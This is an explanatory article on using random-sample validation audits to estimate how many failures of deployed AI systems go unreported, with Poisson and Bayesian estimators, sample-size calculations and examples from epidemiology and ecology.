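# Validation audits that measure how many AI deployment failures go unreported

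## Why failure reports alone cannot give the failure rate

Companies that run AI systems for the public count the failures they learn about from automatic flags, user complaints and staff escalations. This count leaves out an unknown share of failures. A validation audit, which statisticians call a validation substudy, measures that share. Reviewers closely examine a random sample of ordinary interactions and check which of the failures they find were already in the company's records. The company can then estimate how often its system fails and how often it learns of a failure. Survey statisticians and epidemiologists developed the method decades before chatbots existed.

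Suppose a service handles 100 million interactions a month. An interaction is the unit that the company counts and reviews, such as one model response or one complete run by an agent (a model that carries out a task over several steps). A failure is an interaction that meets a written definition of unacceptable behaviour. Last month staff confirmed 1,000 reported failures. Dividing 1,000 by 100 million gives a rate of one failure in 100,000 interactions, which is correct only if the 1,000 include every failure that month.

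### How a failure drops out of the count

Users can report only the failures they notice, and often nothing looks wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a widely deployed language model that runs on users' own devices, found that the model's confident errors looked the same on the surface as its confident correct answers. Some users may even like output that a reviewer would object to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a separate set of user feedback, exchanges with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got thumbs-up ratings more often than usual. The study rated the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and people who press feedback buttons are self-selected, so the finding doesn't carry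 over to failures in general. Still, a good rating doesn't rule out some kinds of failure.

Users who notice a failure mostly don't report it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of the coding assistant Cider Chat for nine weeks, over about 36,000 conversation turns. They pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of those turns, or 0.6%, and in about 2% of conversations. The 0.6% is a share of all turns, good and bad, and annoyed users may well be more likely than contented ones to press a button, so it is not the chance that a user reports a failure. It would be surprising if that chance were high, though.

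Automatic flags don't depend on users. A classifier scores each interaction and the system flags those above a threshold, so it misses failures that score low. Some interactions may also go unmonitored. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether agents are following their users' instructions when they take consequential actions, such as deleting data. According to the guide, the system can miss problems and can flag legitimate activity. It does not cover requests that developers send through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, although other safety checks still apply to them.

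Staff then triage the flags and complaints. Because a flag may be a false alarm, they have to decide whether a failure occurred, sometimes with little evidence. OpenAI notes that an alert may arrive with no stated reason, and that its alerts are not a complete audit history. Staff who work from records like these will sometimes dismiss a real failure.

A hypothetical example shows how these losses compound. Suppose users notice 40% of failures and complain about 5% of those, or 2% of all failures. Suppose also that the classifier flags 10% of failures, independently of user complaints. Together, complaints and the classifier catch about 12% of failures (1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.118). If triage staff confirm 85% of the real failures that reach them, only about 10% of all failures are counted.

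### What the count can pin down

Four quantities describe the situation.

- The true failure rate, λ, is the number of failures per interaction, reported or not.
- The detection probability, p, is the chance that a failure becomes a report through routine channels. A report here is any flag, complaint or escalation that identifies a failure, and it counts once staff have confirmed it.
- The reported rate, μ, is the number of reported failures per interaction, so μ = λp.
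- The missed rate, ν, is the number of unreported failures per interaction, so ν = λ(1 − p).

The last two add up to λ. In the example, the company has a good estimate of μ (1,000 in 100 million, or 1 in 100,000), but it wants to know λ.

The usual model for monthly report counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens when it has many independent chances to happen. Its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so a service that expects 1,000 reports a month will see a typical fluctuation of about 32, and the count will fall between roughly 940 and 1,060 in 19 months out of 20. The company can therefore estimate μ to within about 6% from a single month's count, though the count varies more than this when failures come in bursts.

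The trouble starts when it tries to get from μ to λ. Write N for the number of interactions that nobody has audited, which for now is all 100 million, and z for the reported failures among them. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, set out the standard model in two steps. First, failures occur, and their number follows a Poisson distribution with mean Nλ. Second, each failure independently becomes a report with probability p. To find the probability of seeing exactly z reports, one adds up the ways it could happen with k missed failures alongside them, for every k from zero upwards:

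P(z) = Σₖ [e^(−Nλ) (Nλ)^(z+k) / (z+k)!] × [(z+k)! / (z! k!)] pᶻ (1 − p)ᵏ

The factorials of z + k cancel, the sum over k comes to e^(Nλ(1−p)), and what remains is

P(z) = e^(−Nλp) (Nλp)ᶻ / z!

The number of reports again follows a Poisson distribution, with mean Nλp. The two unknowns, λ and p, appear only as the product λp, so any two pairs with the same product give every possible number of reports the same probability. Statisticians say that λ and p are not separately identifiable. *A Double-Sampling Approach for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for a Poisson Rate Parameter* (Stamey, Young and Cecchini, 2003) gives the example of a rate of 10 with a detection probability of 0.2 and a rate of 4 with a detection probability of 0.5, which both produce an average of 2 observed events.

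For the service, these three situations all produce about 1,000 reports:

| True failure rate λ | Detection probability p | Failures in the month | Reported | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The first row is the naive reading, which assumes that every failure is reported (λ = μ and p = 1). Brennan and colleagues point out that this solution is always available, so no number of reports can rule it out. The other two rows differ by a factor of five in how often the system fails and by a factor of nine in how many failures nobody at the company knows about. After a year, the company would have about 12,000 reports and a much more precise estimate of μ, but it would be just as uncertain about how to split μ into λ and p.

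Breaking the reports down by country, product and week may not be enough to separate the failure rate from the reporting rate. A company could fit these data with a model called Pogit, which joins a Poisson regression for failures to a logistic regression for reporting, so that some variables affect failures and others affect reporting. Brennan and colleagues examined how well this model separates the two. They restate an earlier result by Papadopoulos and Silva that two different sets of coefficients can predict exactly the same reports. An analyst can resolve this ambiguity by knowing in advance the direction of some effect on reporting, or by naming a variable that affects reporting but not failures. The estimates can still be poor. In a simplified version with one variable for failures and a separate one for reporting, the error in the estimated reporting effect grew at least in proportion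 to the effect itself. In simulations with 50 data points, the 95% interval for that effect always included zero, so the analyst could not tell whether the variable made reporting more or less likely.

A large service has far more data than that, which shrinks the error. But the estimate would still depend on the assumption about which variables affect which others, and the company can't verify that assumption from the reports.

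### Why a pre-release estimate does not settle the matter

Most companies test a system before they release it, so they start with some idea of λ. Bayesian statistics can combine that idea with the reports. The prior is a probability distribution describing what the company believed about λ before it saw the reports. The posterior is the distribution it should hold after reweighting each possible value of λ by how well that value predicts the reports.

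Suppose testers ran 100,000 trial interactions and found 5 failures, or 1 in 20,000. With a standard choice of prior (a gamma distribution that carries the weight of those tests), the average of the posterior is

(5 + z) / (100,000 + Np)

With z = 1,000 and N = 100 million, the new estimate of the failure rate depends only on p. If p is 1, the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, and the system looks five times safer than it did in testing. If p is 0.2, the estimate stays at 1 in 20,000. If p is 0.1, it rises to about 1 in 10,000, twice the rate estimated from testing. So without knowing p, the company can't tell from the month's reports whether the system is more or less safe than it seemed in testing.

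The company could also put a prior on p. The posterior would then stretch along the curve of all pairs with λp = 1 in 100,000, and the two priors would determine which part of the curve gets the most weight. If the company trusts its tests and knows nothing about p, the calculation will mostly return the tests' figure for λ and a guess that p is about 0.2. That may be reasonable, but the reports would no longer serve as a check on the tests, which the company needs if real users behave differently from testers.

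Researchers in other fields have met the same difficulty. Brennan and colleagues describe how Stoner and others, studying tuberculosis in Brazil, used World Health Organization estimates to form a prior on the overall reporting rate and stressed that their results depended strongly on that prior. Stamey and colleagues criticise estimating the priors from the under-reported counts themselves. Two quite different combinations of λ and p can generate essentially the same counts, so this method can return roughly the same estimates for both.

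The most common shortcut is probably to update on the reports as if they were complete, which implicitly sets p, the probability that a failure is reported, to 1. A thousand events are then enough to make the error bars very narrow, even though the estimate may be wrong.

### What an audit adds, and where the idea came from

In an audit, reviewers find failures in a random sample without using the reports, and the company then checks whether each failure had already been reported. If the second row of the table is correct, about half of the failures in the sample will already have reports; if the third row is correct, about one in ten will. The counts therefore distinguish the two rows, and an estimator can use them to estimate λ and p, provided that the sample is large enough to contain some failures. Rechecking the 1,000 confirmed reports, however carefully, would not distinguish the rows,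 because those reports include only failures that the company caught.

The idea of taking a cheap measurement on many cases and a better one on a few goes back to a question that Jerzy Neyman could not answer on the spot. At a conference in Washington in 1937, Milton Friedman and Sidney Wilcox asked him how to divide the budget for a survey of household spending between a large sample of families asked only about their income, which was cheap, and a small sample interviewed in detail about their spending, which was expensive. The solution first appeared in 1938 under the name of double sampling, and *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (Neyman, 1952) reprints it. Double sampling doesn't always give a lower variance for the same budget. In one of Neyman's worked examples, where the expensive measurement cost four times as much as the cheap one, its variance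 was nearly 6% higher than that of spending the whole budget on direct interviews. When the expensive measurement cost 40 times as much, direct interviewing had the higher variance, by more than 46%. An AI company's costs are well towards the end of this range that favours double sampling, since it collects its reports anyway and pays extra only for the reviews.

Survey statisticians soon applied two-phase designs to nonresponse, a problem closer to missing reports. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field published by Statistics Canada, describes a 1946 proposal by Hansen and Hurwitz to contact everyone by mail first, then send interviewers to a subsample of those who never replied. People who don't respond to a survey or report a failure may differ from those who do, so someone has to check a sample of them.

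In the designs of Neyman and of Hansen and Hurwitz, the cheap step gave incomplete data but not wrong data. Later work dealt with measurements that contain errors. As Evans, Guttman and colleagues recount, Bross showed in 1954 that correcting a proportion for misclassification requires the classifier's false positive and false negative rates. In 1970, Tenenbein proposed obtaining these rates by passing part of the sample through a second classifier that makes no errors. Failure reports confirmed by staff are a simpler case, because if the staff are right, the only remaining errors are unreported failures. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, cite Tenenbein's design as a forerunner of their own, in which a language model labels outputs at low cost and people verify a selection of the labels.

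Epidemiologists applied the idea to counts of deaths. Whittemore and Gong (1991), in *Poisson Regression with Misclassified Counts*, wanted to know whether European countries differed in cervical cancer mortality or only in how doctors filled in death certificates. Their extra data came from an exercise, described by Stamey and colleagues, in which a sample of physicians completed a death certificate from a case history. The share of correct certificates gave the detection probability. Sposto, Preston and colleagues, in *The effect of diagnostic misclassification on noncancer and cancer mortality dose response*, studied atomic-bomb survivors and got their error rates from autopsies. This is closer to an audit because the cases were real.

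Whittemore and Gong concluded that certification errors exaggerated the differences between countries without fully explaining them. A company's own counts can exaggerate differences in the same way. If reports rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a month after a new release, the new model may fail twice as often, or the company may have made the complaint button easier to find.

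## Estimating missed failures from a fully reviewed random sample

To tell whether the model got worse or the complaint button got better, the company needs to count some failures that nobody reported. Suppose it picks 1 million of the month's 100 million interactions at random, and reviewers who examine the whole sample find 20 failures. Staff then search the company's records and find confirmed reports for 10 of the 20.

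The audit covers n = 1 million interactions, leaving N = 99 million unaudited, and finds t = 20 failures. Of these, x = 10 already had reports and m = t − x = 10 did not. The month's 1,000 reports include the 10 in the sample, so z = 990 reports come from outside it. The calculations below assume the reviewers' judgments are correct, and reviewer mistakes would bias the results.

### Splitting failures into two counts

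The two-step model of failures and reports applies inside the sample too, with n in place of N. The probability of finding exactly x reported and m missed failures is therefore

P(x, m) = [e^(−nλ) (nλ)^(x+m) / (x+m)!] × [(x+m)! / (x! m!)] pˣ (1 − p)ᵐ

The factorial of x + m cancels. Since λp = μ, λ(1 − p) = ν and λ = μ + ν, everything else separates into two factors:

P(x, m) = [e^(−nμ) (nμ)ˣ / x!] × [e^(−nν) (nν)ᵐ / m!]

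Each factor is a Poisson probability, one with mean nμ and the other with mean nν, so for fixed values of λ and p, the numbers of reported and missed failures are independent. Knowing how many failures have reports then doesn't help anyone predict how many don't. If the failure rate changes from month to month, a month with a higher rate will tend to have more of both.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of a Poisson rate (the value that gives the observed data the highest probability) is the count divided by the number of chances to observe it. Reported failures come to light everywhere, in the audit and outside it. Missed failures come to light only in the audit. So

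- μ̂ = (z + x) / (N + n) = 1,000 / 100 million, or 1 in 100,000
- ν̂ = m / n = 10 / 1 million, or 1 in 100,000
- λ̂ = μ̂ + ν̂, or 1 in 50,000
- p̂ = μ̂ / λ̂ = 0.5

The service fails about twice as often as its reports suggest, and it learns of about half its failures.

Stamey and colleagues reached the same estimator by maximising the joint likelihood of λ and p. In the notation used here, their formula is

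λ̂ = [N(t − x) + n(t + z)] / [n(N + n)]

Replacing t with x + m turns the numerator into (N + n)m + n(z + x). Dividing by n(N + n) leaves m/n + (z + x)/(N + n), which is ν̂ + μ̂.

In this form, the count x enters only as part of the total number of reports, which the company already had, so nearly all the new information the reviewers provide about λ is in m. But x is still useful as a check. With 1,000 reports in 100 million interactions, a random sample of one million should contain about 10 reported failures. If reviewers recognised only two or three, the company should suspect that the sample wasn't random or that the reviewers were overlooking failures.

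Epidemiologists use a version that estimates the number of cases instead of a rate. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes it for places such as retirement communities, where some residents come forward for testing and staff then test a random sample of everyone. The estimated total is the number of cases found by voluntary testing, plus the number found only by the random sample divided by the sampling rate. For the AI service, that is 1,000 + 10/0.01, or 2,000 failures in the month.

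The method assumes nothing about why people volunteer. Likewise, the users who complain need not be representative, and some failures can be far more likely than others to be reported, in which case p is the average probability over all failures. The random sample has to meet stricter conditions, and Lyles and colleagues list four. Selection for the sample and volunteering must not affect each other. Staff must be able to link each result to a person. Nearly everyone in the sample must be reachable and agree to be tested, and the test must be accurate.

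An AI company could easily break the first three. If reviewers file what they find as staff escalations before anyone does the matching, every failure in the sample will look as though the company had caught it. If staff can't use the logs to connect a complaint to a particular interaction, some reported failures will look missed. And if some customers' contracts forbid human review, the estimate covers only the remaining customers, whose failures may differ.

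### How much the routine reports add

A company could ignore its reports and estimate the failure rate from the audit alone, as t/n. In the example, this also gives 1 in 50,000, but including the reports makes the estimate more precise.

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so μ̂ has variance μ/(N + n) and ν̂ has variance ν/n. The two estimates are independent, so their variances add:

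Var(λ̂) = μ/(N + n) + ν/n

With the example's numbers the first term is a hundredth of the second. The standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) comes to 0.0000032, or about 320 failures a month on an estimate of 2,000. The audit alone has variance λ/n and a standard error of about 450 failures a month. Dividing one variance by the other gives

Var(λ̂) / (λ/n) = 1 − pN/(N + n)

For any large service, N is much larger than n, so this is close to 1 − p. The reports determine the reported part of the failure rate almost exactly but do not reduce the uncertainty about the missed part.

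| Detection probability p | Variance of λ̂, as a share of the audit-only variance | Audit-only sample with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 times as large |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 times as large |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.1 times as large |

The reports therefore help most where they were already nearly complete. A company that catches one failure in ten learns about λ almost entirely from the audit, and gathering more reports won't change that. Stamey and colleagues ran simulations with a true rate of 20, where an estimate from a thorough search of one unit of area alone has a variance of 20. Adding a quick search of 50 more units reduced the mean squared error to 2.4 when the quick search caught 90% of events, but only to 12.2 when it caught 40%. At 40%, a quick search of just 2.5 units would have reduced it to 14.3.

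Medical data show a similar gain. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area had had a recurrence. Hospitals had reported some recurrences, and registry staff checked the medical records of a random 200 patients. They found 31 recurrences, 12 with validated hospital reports and 19 without. There were 52 more validated reports outside the sample. Combining the reports with the sample gave an estimate of 161.5 recurrences with a standard error of 19.1, while the sample alone gave 159.5 with a standard error of 23.7. The variance of the combined estimate was therefore about 65% of the variance from the sample alone. The hospitals had reported about 40% of the estimated total, so the rule of thumb predicts 60%, which is close given that recurrence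 was far more common than the rule assumes.

Doerfler and colleagues also distinguish estimating the number of cases in a particular population from estimating the underlying rate that produced them. When estimating the number, the reported cases are a known count with no sampling error, and a large sample leaves fewer people whose status must be estimated, so the standard error should be smaller. This adjustment mattered in Atlanta, where the sample included a fifth of the patients. For a company that audits 1% of its interactions, the two standard errors are almost the same (315 and 318 failures).

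The reports do more for the estimate of p. Its approximate variance, in the formula Stamey and colleagues give, is

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)(n + pN) / [λn(N + n)]

With a large N, this is about p times the variance from the audit alone, so here the reports are more valuable when the detection probability is low. Suppose the service catches a tenth of its failures, and reviewers find 100 failures in a million interactions, 10 of them with reports. The audit alone gives p̂ = 0.1 with a standard error of 0.03, because it uses only 10 reported failures. Using all 1,000 reports reduces the standard error to about 0.01.

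### A worked example with birds' nests

Stamey and colleagues tried their estimator on the nests of gallinules, a kind of water bird, along canals in a Louisiana wildlife refuge. Observers searched 4,300 feet of bank quickly and saw 21 nests. They searched another 500 feet both quickly and thoroughly, and the two searches together found 11 nests there. A nest corresponds to a failure, a nest seen in a quick search to a reported failure, and the 500 feet to the audited sample.

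The paper's text has the quick search finding 7 of those 11 nests, which would mean that it missed 4. Measuring length in thousands of feet (N = 4.3 and n = 0.5), this gives

μ̂ = (21 + 7)/4.8 = 5.8 and ν̂ = 4/0.5 = 8

for a total of 13.8 nests per 1,000 feet and a detection probability of 0.42. But the results printed in the paper are 19.21 nests per 1,000 feet and 0.27. Those figures follow if the quick search found 4 nests and missed 7:

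μ̂ = (21 + 4)/4.8 = 5.21, ν̂ = 7/0.5 = 14, λ̂ = 19.21, p̂ = 5.21/19.21 = 0.27

The variance is 5.21/4.8 + 14/0.5 = 29.1. Its square root, 5.39, matches the printed standard error of 5.40 apart from rounding. In the original account, published in *The Texas Journal of Science* (1994), Charles Anderson, Thomas Bratcher and Khalil Kutran wrote that they found four nests in the quick search and had overlooked seven. So the 2003 paper swapped the two numbers in its text but used the right ones in its calculation. An auditor could easily make the same mistake by entering the reported failures as the missed ones, which would have cut this estimate by more than a quarter.

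The thorough search alone gives 22 nests per 1,000 feet with a standard error of 6.63. Stamey and colleagues call the 19% reduction to 5.40 modest and attribute its small size to the low detection probability. The 19% slightly overstates the improvement because the two standard errors use different estimates of the nesting rate, and a lower estimated rate automatically gives a smaller standard error. With a rate of 19.21 in both formulas, the reduction is 13%.

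### The Bayesian version

The maximum-likelihood formulas can mislead when reviewers find few missed failures. If m is zero, they give a missed rate of zero with a standard error of zero, which is not credible. Standard confidence intervals can also be unreliable when m is small but positive. In one of Doerfler and colleagues' simulations, with 50 cases among 1,000 people, a random sample of 100 contained about three missed cases on average. A standard 95% confidence interval included the true number of cases only 87% of the time, compared with 94% for a Bayesian interval.

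A convenient prior for a rate is the gamma distribution. Gamma(a, b) has mean a/b and standard deviation √a/b, and it carries about as much information as having seen a events in b interactions. For a probability, the usual choice is the beta distribution: Beta(1, 1) treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and larger numbers express more confidence. Suppose λ has a Gamma(α + β, r) prior and p, independently, has a Beta(α, β) prior. Their joint density is proportional to

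λ^(α+β−1) e^(−rλ) × p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1)

To express this in terms of μ and ν, substitute λ = μ + ν and p = μ/(μ + ν), and divide by μ + ν, the factor that accounts for the change of variables. All the powers of μ + ν cancel, which leaves

μ^(α−1) e^(−rμ) × ν^(β−1) e^(−rν)

So μ and ν have independent priors, Gamma(α, r) and Gamma(β, r). The data also split into independent counts, so the analyst can update the two rates separately. To update a gamma prior, one adds the number of events to its first parameter and the number of interactions to its second:

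- μ given the data is Gamma(α + z + x, r + N + n)
- ν given the data is Gamma(β + m, r + n)

The reports, z and x, appear only in the first line. Without an audit, n and m are zero, so the belief about ν remains Gamma(β, r) however many reports the company received.

With α = β = 1 and r = 100,000, the prior means are one reported and one missed failure per 100,000 interactions, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean, and every value of p is equally likely. The table shows how beliefs change, in failures per 100 million interactions (mean ± standard deviation).

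| | Reported failures | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1,000 ± 1,000 | 1,000 ± 1,000 |
| After 1,000 reports and no audit | 1,000 ± 32 | 1,000 ± 1,000 |
| After an audit with x = 10 and m = 10 | 1,000 ± 32 | 1,000 ± 302 |

After the audit, the distribution of ν is Gamma(11, 1,100,000). Its mean is still 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, but its standard deviation has fallen from 0.00001 to 0.000003. There is a 95% probability that the missed rate is between about 500 and 1,670 per 100 million interactions, which puts p between about 0.37 and 0.67. The mean is unchanged only because the reviewers found as many missed failures as the prior predicted. If they had found 90, the mean would have risen to about 8 in 100,000.

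This separation depends on the choice of prior. Lukacs (1955) showed in *A Characterization of the Gamma Distribution* that two independent positive quantities can have a sum that is independent of their proportions only if both follow gamma distributions. Under any other pair of independent priors on λ and p, μ and ν are therefore dependent before any data are collected. Reports alone will then shift the belief about missed failures because of the prior, without any evidence about those failures.

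If the company in the earlier case, with 5 failures in 100,000 trial interactions, still has no idea about p, a Gamma(5, 100,000) prior for λ gives an average missed rate of 2.5 in 100,000. The 1,000 reports raise this to about 3.1 in 100,000, because there were fewer reports than the company expected from the tests and the calculation attributes some of the shortfall to poor reporting. That could be right, or the tests could have been harder than real use. Adding the audit's 10 missed failures lowers the estimate to about 1.1 in 100,000. The estimates from the two priors differed by a factor of three before the audit and by about 14% after it.

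Anderson, Bratcher and Kutran saw this effect when they counted parked bicycles in Lafayette, Louisiana. They counted all the bicycles on three streets by going door to door, but recorded which were visible from the road on only two of them. They therefore knew more about λ, the number of bicycles per house, than about p, the probability that a bicycle was visible. On five more streets they only looked from the road, where they expected to see about 137 bicycles and saw 107. Their estimate of λ fell from 1.77 to 1.64, and their estimate of p fell from 0.64 to 0.59. The estimated number of hidden bicycles per house, λ(1 − p), rose slightly, from about 0.63 to 0.67, even though they had not looked for hidden bicycles on the five extra streets.

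Their analysis of the nests just missed the convenient form because the first parameter of their gamma prior was 12 and the sum α + β was 13. The cancellation therefore failed, and they had to use hypergeometric functions, which are infinite series. The printed answers, 16.05 nests per 1,000 feet and a detection probability of 0.36, don't follow from their formulas, which give about 19.9 and 0.29. Changing the 12 to 13 would have reduced the calculation to 26/4.8 + 8/0.5 = 21.4 nests. The gap between 19.9 and 21.4 shows how much an arbitrary detail of the prior can matter when the data include only seven missed nests.

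### Using expert judgment about p

An audit costs money and takes time, and a company that deletes its logs after a month can't audit last year's interactions. The alternative is to ask people who know the reporting system what share of failures it catches, and to turn their answers into a prior on p.

Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2019), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, did this in the Brazilian tuberculosis study mentioned earlier. They had no complete count for any of the 557 regions, so they started from national estimates of the share of cases detected: 91% in 2012, 84% in 2013 and 87% in 2014, each with a wide margin of error. They converted these into a prior centred on a reporting rate of about 88%. They then widened the prior to a range of roughly 70% to 96%, because simulations had shown that their prediction intervals became unreliable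 when a narrow prior was even slightly off. They concluded that potentially tens of thousands of cases went unreported each year.

The argument for this approach is that a rough correction is better than none, but the correction can't be more accurate than the experts' estimate of p. If the AI company's staff are sure that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the 1,000 reports imply between about 1,400 and 3,300 failures a month. If p is really 0.1, the true figure is 10,000, far outside that range, and collecting more reports won't reveal the mistake.

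Stoner and colleagues ran simulations that varied how tight the prior was and what share of the counts were complete. A tighter prior reduced prediction error, but complete counts reduced it more. They recommend using complete counts where possible and say a validation study can be less subjective than a prior, depending on the quality of its data.

A company can also combine an expert prior with an audit, but the prior's weight matters. A Beta(α, β) prior counts for about as much as α + β reviewed failures. Beta(50, 50), which puts p between about 0.4 and 0.6, would outweigh the 20 failures in the example's audit five to one. If the experts were wrong, the audit would barely correct the estimate. A weaker prior such as Beta(2, 2) still makes values of p near 0 or 1 unlikely, but lets the audit data change the estimate much more.

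### Letting the rates vary across the service

The analysis so far uses one λ and one p for the whole service, but a company may also want to know whether it misses more failures in Portuguese than in English, or in one product than in another. Stoner and colleagues found such differences between regions of Brazil. Regions where few patients began treatment within a day had roughly two-thirds the reporting probability of regions where nearly all did. From this, the researchers could see where surveillance needed more money.

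The simplest approach is to apply the estimators to each group separately, but each group may then have too few failures for a reliable estimate. Twenty failures across ten languages, for example, average only two per language. Pogit, the regression model described earlier, instead uses data from all the groups together to estimate the effects of language, product and other variables.

Reports alone may not be enough to estimate such a model, but an audit provides direct evidence on both failures and reporting. The number of failures in each group of audited interactions depends on the failure rate λ and not on the reporting probability p. The audit also shows whether each failure was reported or missed, so the analyst can see which features are associated with reporting. Dvorzak and Wagner (2016), in *Sparse Bayesian modelling of underreported count data*, combined such validation data with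 variable selection, a procedure that drops variables with little apparent effect, and applied the method to deaths from cervical cancer. A company with dozens of candidate variables and few audited failures would find it hard to avoid dropping some variables.

The company doesn't need the regression to estimate the overall failure rate, where adding variables mostly adds ways to get the model wrong. *Estimation of Poisson mean with under‐reported counts* (Sengupta, Banerjee and Roy, 2020) develops likelihood methods for the mean alone, again using validation data, and applies them to deaths from heat. The regression is useful when the company has to choose which product to fix or where to improve reporting. Even then, its estimates for a language in which reviewers found no failures will come almost entirely from other languages, and the company shouldn't treat them as measurements of that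 language.

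## How large the audit must be

The audit of 1 million interactions put the detection probability p between about 0.35 and 0.65. Whether that is precise enough depends on what the company wants to decide. Suppose it will withdraw the model if the true failure rate is above 1 in 20,000, the rate its testers found before release. With 1,000 reports a month, the failure rate would be that high only if p were below 0.2, which the audit makes very unlikely. If the limit is 1 in 40,000, though, the failure rate is too high if p is below 0.4. Because 0.4 lies inside the interval, the company needs a larger audit.

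In practice, an audit breaks the trade-off between λ and p when the interval for p is narrow enough to settle a decision like this one. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies a similar test in its proposal that hospitals audit the errors clinicians and language models share. If the confidence interval includes the threshold for action, the hospital must have experts judge more cases or restrict the model's use.

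### Precision depends on the number of missed failures

Since μ = λp and ν = λ(1 − p), the odds that the company detects a failure, p/(1 − p), equal μ/ν. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln μ − ln ν

The company estimates μ from z + x reports and ν from m missed failures. A Poisson count with mean k has standard deviation √k, which is a fraction 1/√k of the mean. A small fractional error in a number is roughly the error in its logarithm, so the logarithm of the count has a variance of about 1/k. The two counts are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the log-odds of p is about

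√(1/(z + x) + 1/m)

With 1,000 reports and 10 missed failures, the standard error of the log-odds is √(0.001 + 0.1), or 0.32, and the reports contribute only 1% of the variance. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the log-odds run from −0.62 to 0.62, and p from 0.35 to 0.65.

The number of interactions reviewed, n, does not appear in the formula. It matters only because reading more interactions turns up more missed failures. To estimate the missed rate ν with a standard error of 20%, the company needs 1/√m = 0.2, or 25 missed failures, and so it must review about

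n ≈ 25/ν

interactions. In the example this is 2.5 million. A standard error of 20% still leaves a 95% interval of about 40% either way. Getting within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 missed failures, or 9.6 million interactions.

The table assumes that p is 0.5 and the service has 100 million interactions a month. The last column gives the interval if reviewers find exactly the expected number of missed failures.

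| True failure rate λ | Interactions audited | Missed failures expected | Chance of finding none | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 500 | almost zero | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 1 in 50,000 (the example) | 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 million | 10 | 0.005% | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 10 million | 100 | almost zero | 0.45 to 0.55 |
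| 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 0.05 | 95% | none |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 million | 5 | 0.7% | 0.22 to 0.78 |

An audit of 1 million interactions is more than large enough to measure the most common failures in the table, but almost useless for the rarest. Those occur once in 10 million interactions, so the service has about ten a month, and the company misses five of them. Reviewers who read every interaction would know exactly what the company missed that month, but they would need to do this for five months to find 25 missed failures and estimate the underlying rate to within 20%.

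Model developers have the same problem before release. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small model to write code that compares secret tokens safely. In 2,000 attempts, neither the original model nor the retrained one typically failed. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that the training had made the failure rarer. Their method, which needs fewer attempts, reverses the effect of the training until failures are common, measures the rate there and extrapolates back. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. But the method estimates how often a model fails on chosen prompts, so a company can't use it to measure what share of its users' failures went unreported.

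Like the standard intervals discussed earlier, the log-odds formula is only a rough guide when m is small. When 95% coverage must be guaranteed, Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, recommend an exact interval calculated from the binomial distribution, which tends to be somewhat too wide. If the audit finds one missed failure in 100,000 interactions, the exact interval for ν runs from about 25 to 5,600 missed failures a month, which puts p between 0.15 and 0.98. If it finds ten in a million, the exact interval for p is 0.35 to 0.68, close to the approximate one.

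Ten is a common minimum in other work too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* suggests reviewing about 1,000 cases when serious harm occurs in 1% of them, which is enough to expect ten harmful cases. It describes this as a minimum for detecting harm, not for estimating it precisely. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes that reviewers will notice any new kind of failure that appears at least ten times in their sample.

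Lawyers do a similar calculation when they search files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Their equivalent of p is recall, the share of relevant documents that the search has found. Estimating recall to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021, *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*). If 1% of documents are relevant, reviewers have to read about 38,500 to find that many. For the AI service, finding 385 failures would require reviewing about 19 million interactions. Because the company also has 1,000 reports from outside the sample, it can reach the same precision by finding about 106 missed failures, which requires reviewing about 10.6 million interactions.

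The company may care more about λ than about p or ν. It already knows the reported part of λ quite well, so it can tolerate a larger error in the missed part. To estimate λ with a relative standard error of ε, the audit must find about (1 − p)²/ε² missed failures. With ε = 0.2, that is about six missed failures at p = 0.5, which takes about 625,000 interactions, and about 20 at p = 0.1.

All these sizes depend on ν, which the company doesn't know when it plans the audit. With 1,000 reports a month, finding 25 missed failures requires reading about 280,000 interactions if p is 0.1, 2.5 million if p is 0.5 and 22.5 million if p is 0.9. So a company has to read far more interactions to show that it catches nearly all its failures than to find out that it misses most of them. This is a reason to start with a small audit and extend it if necessary, provided the company decides beforehand how to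 analyse the result.

### When reviewers find no missed failures

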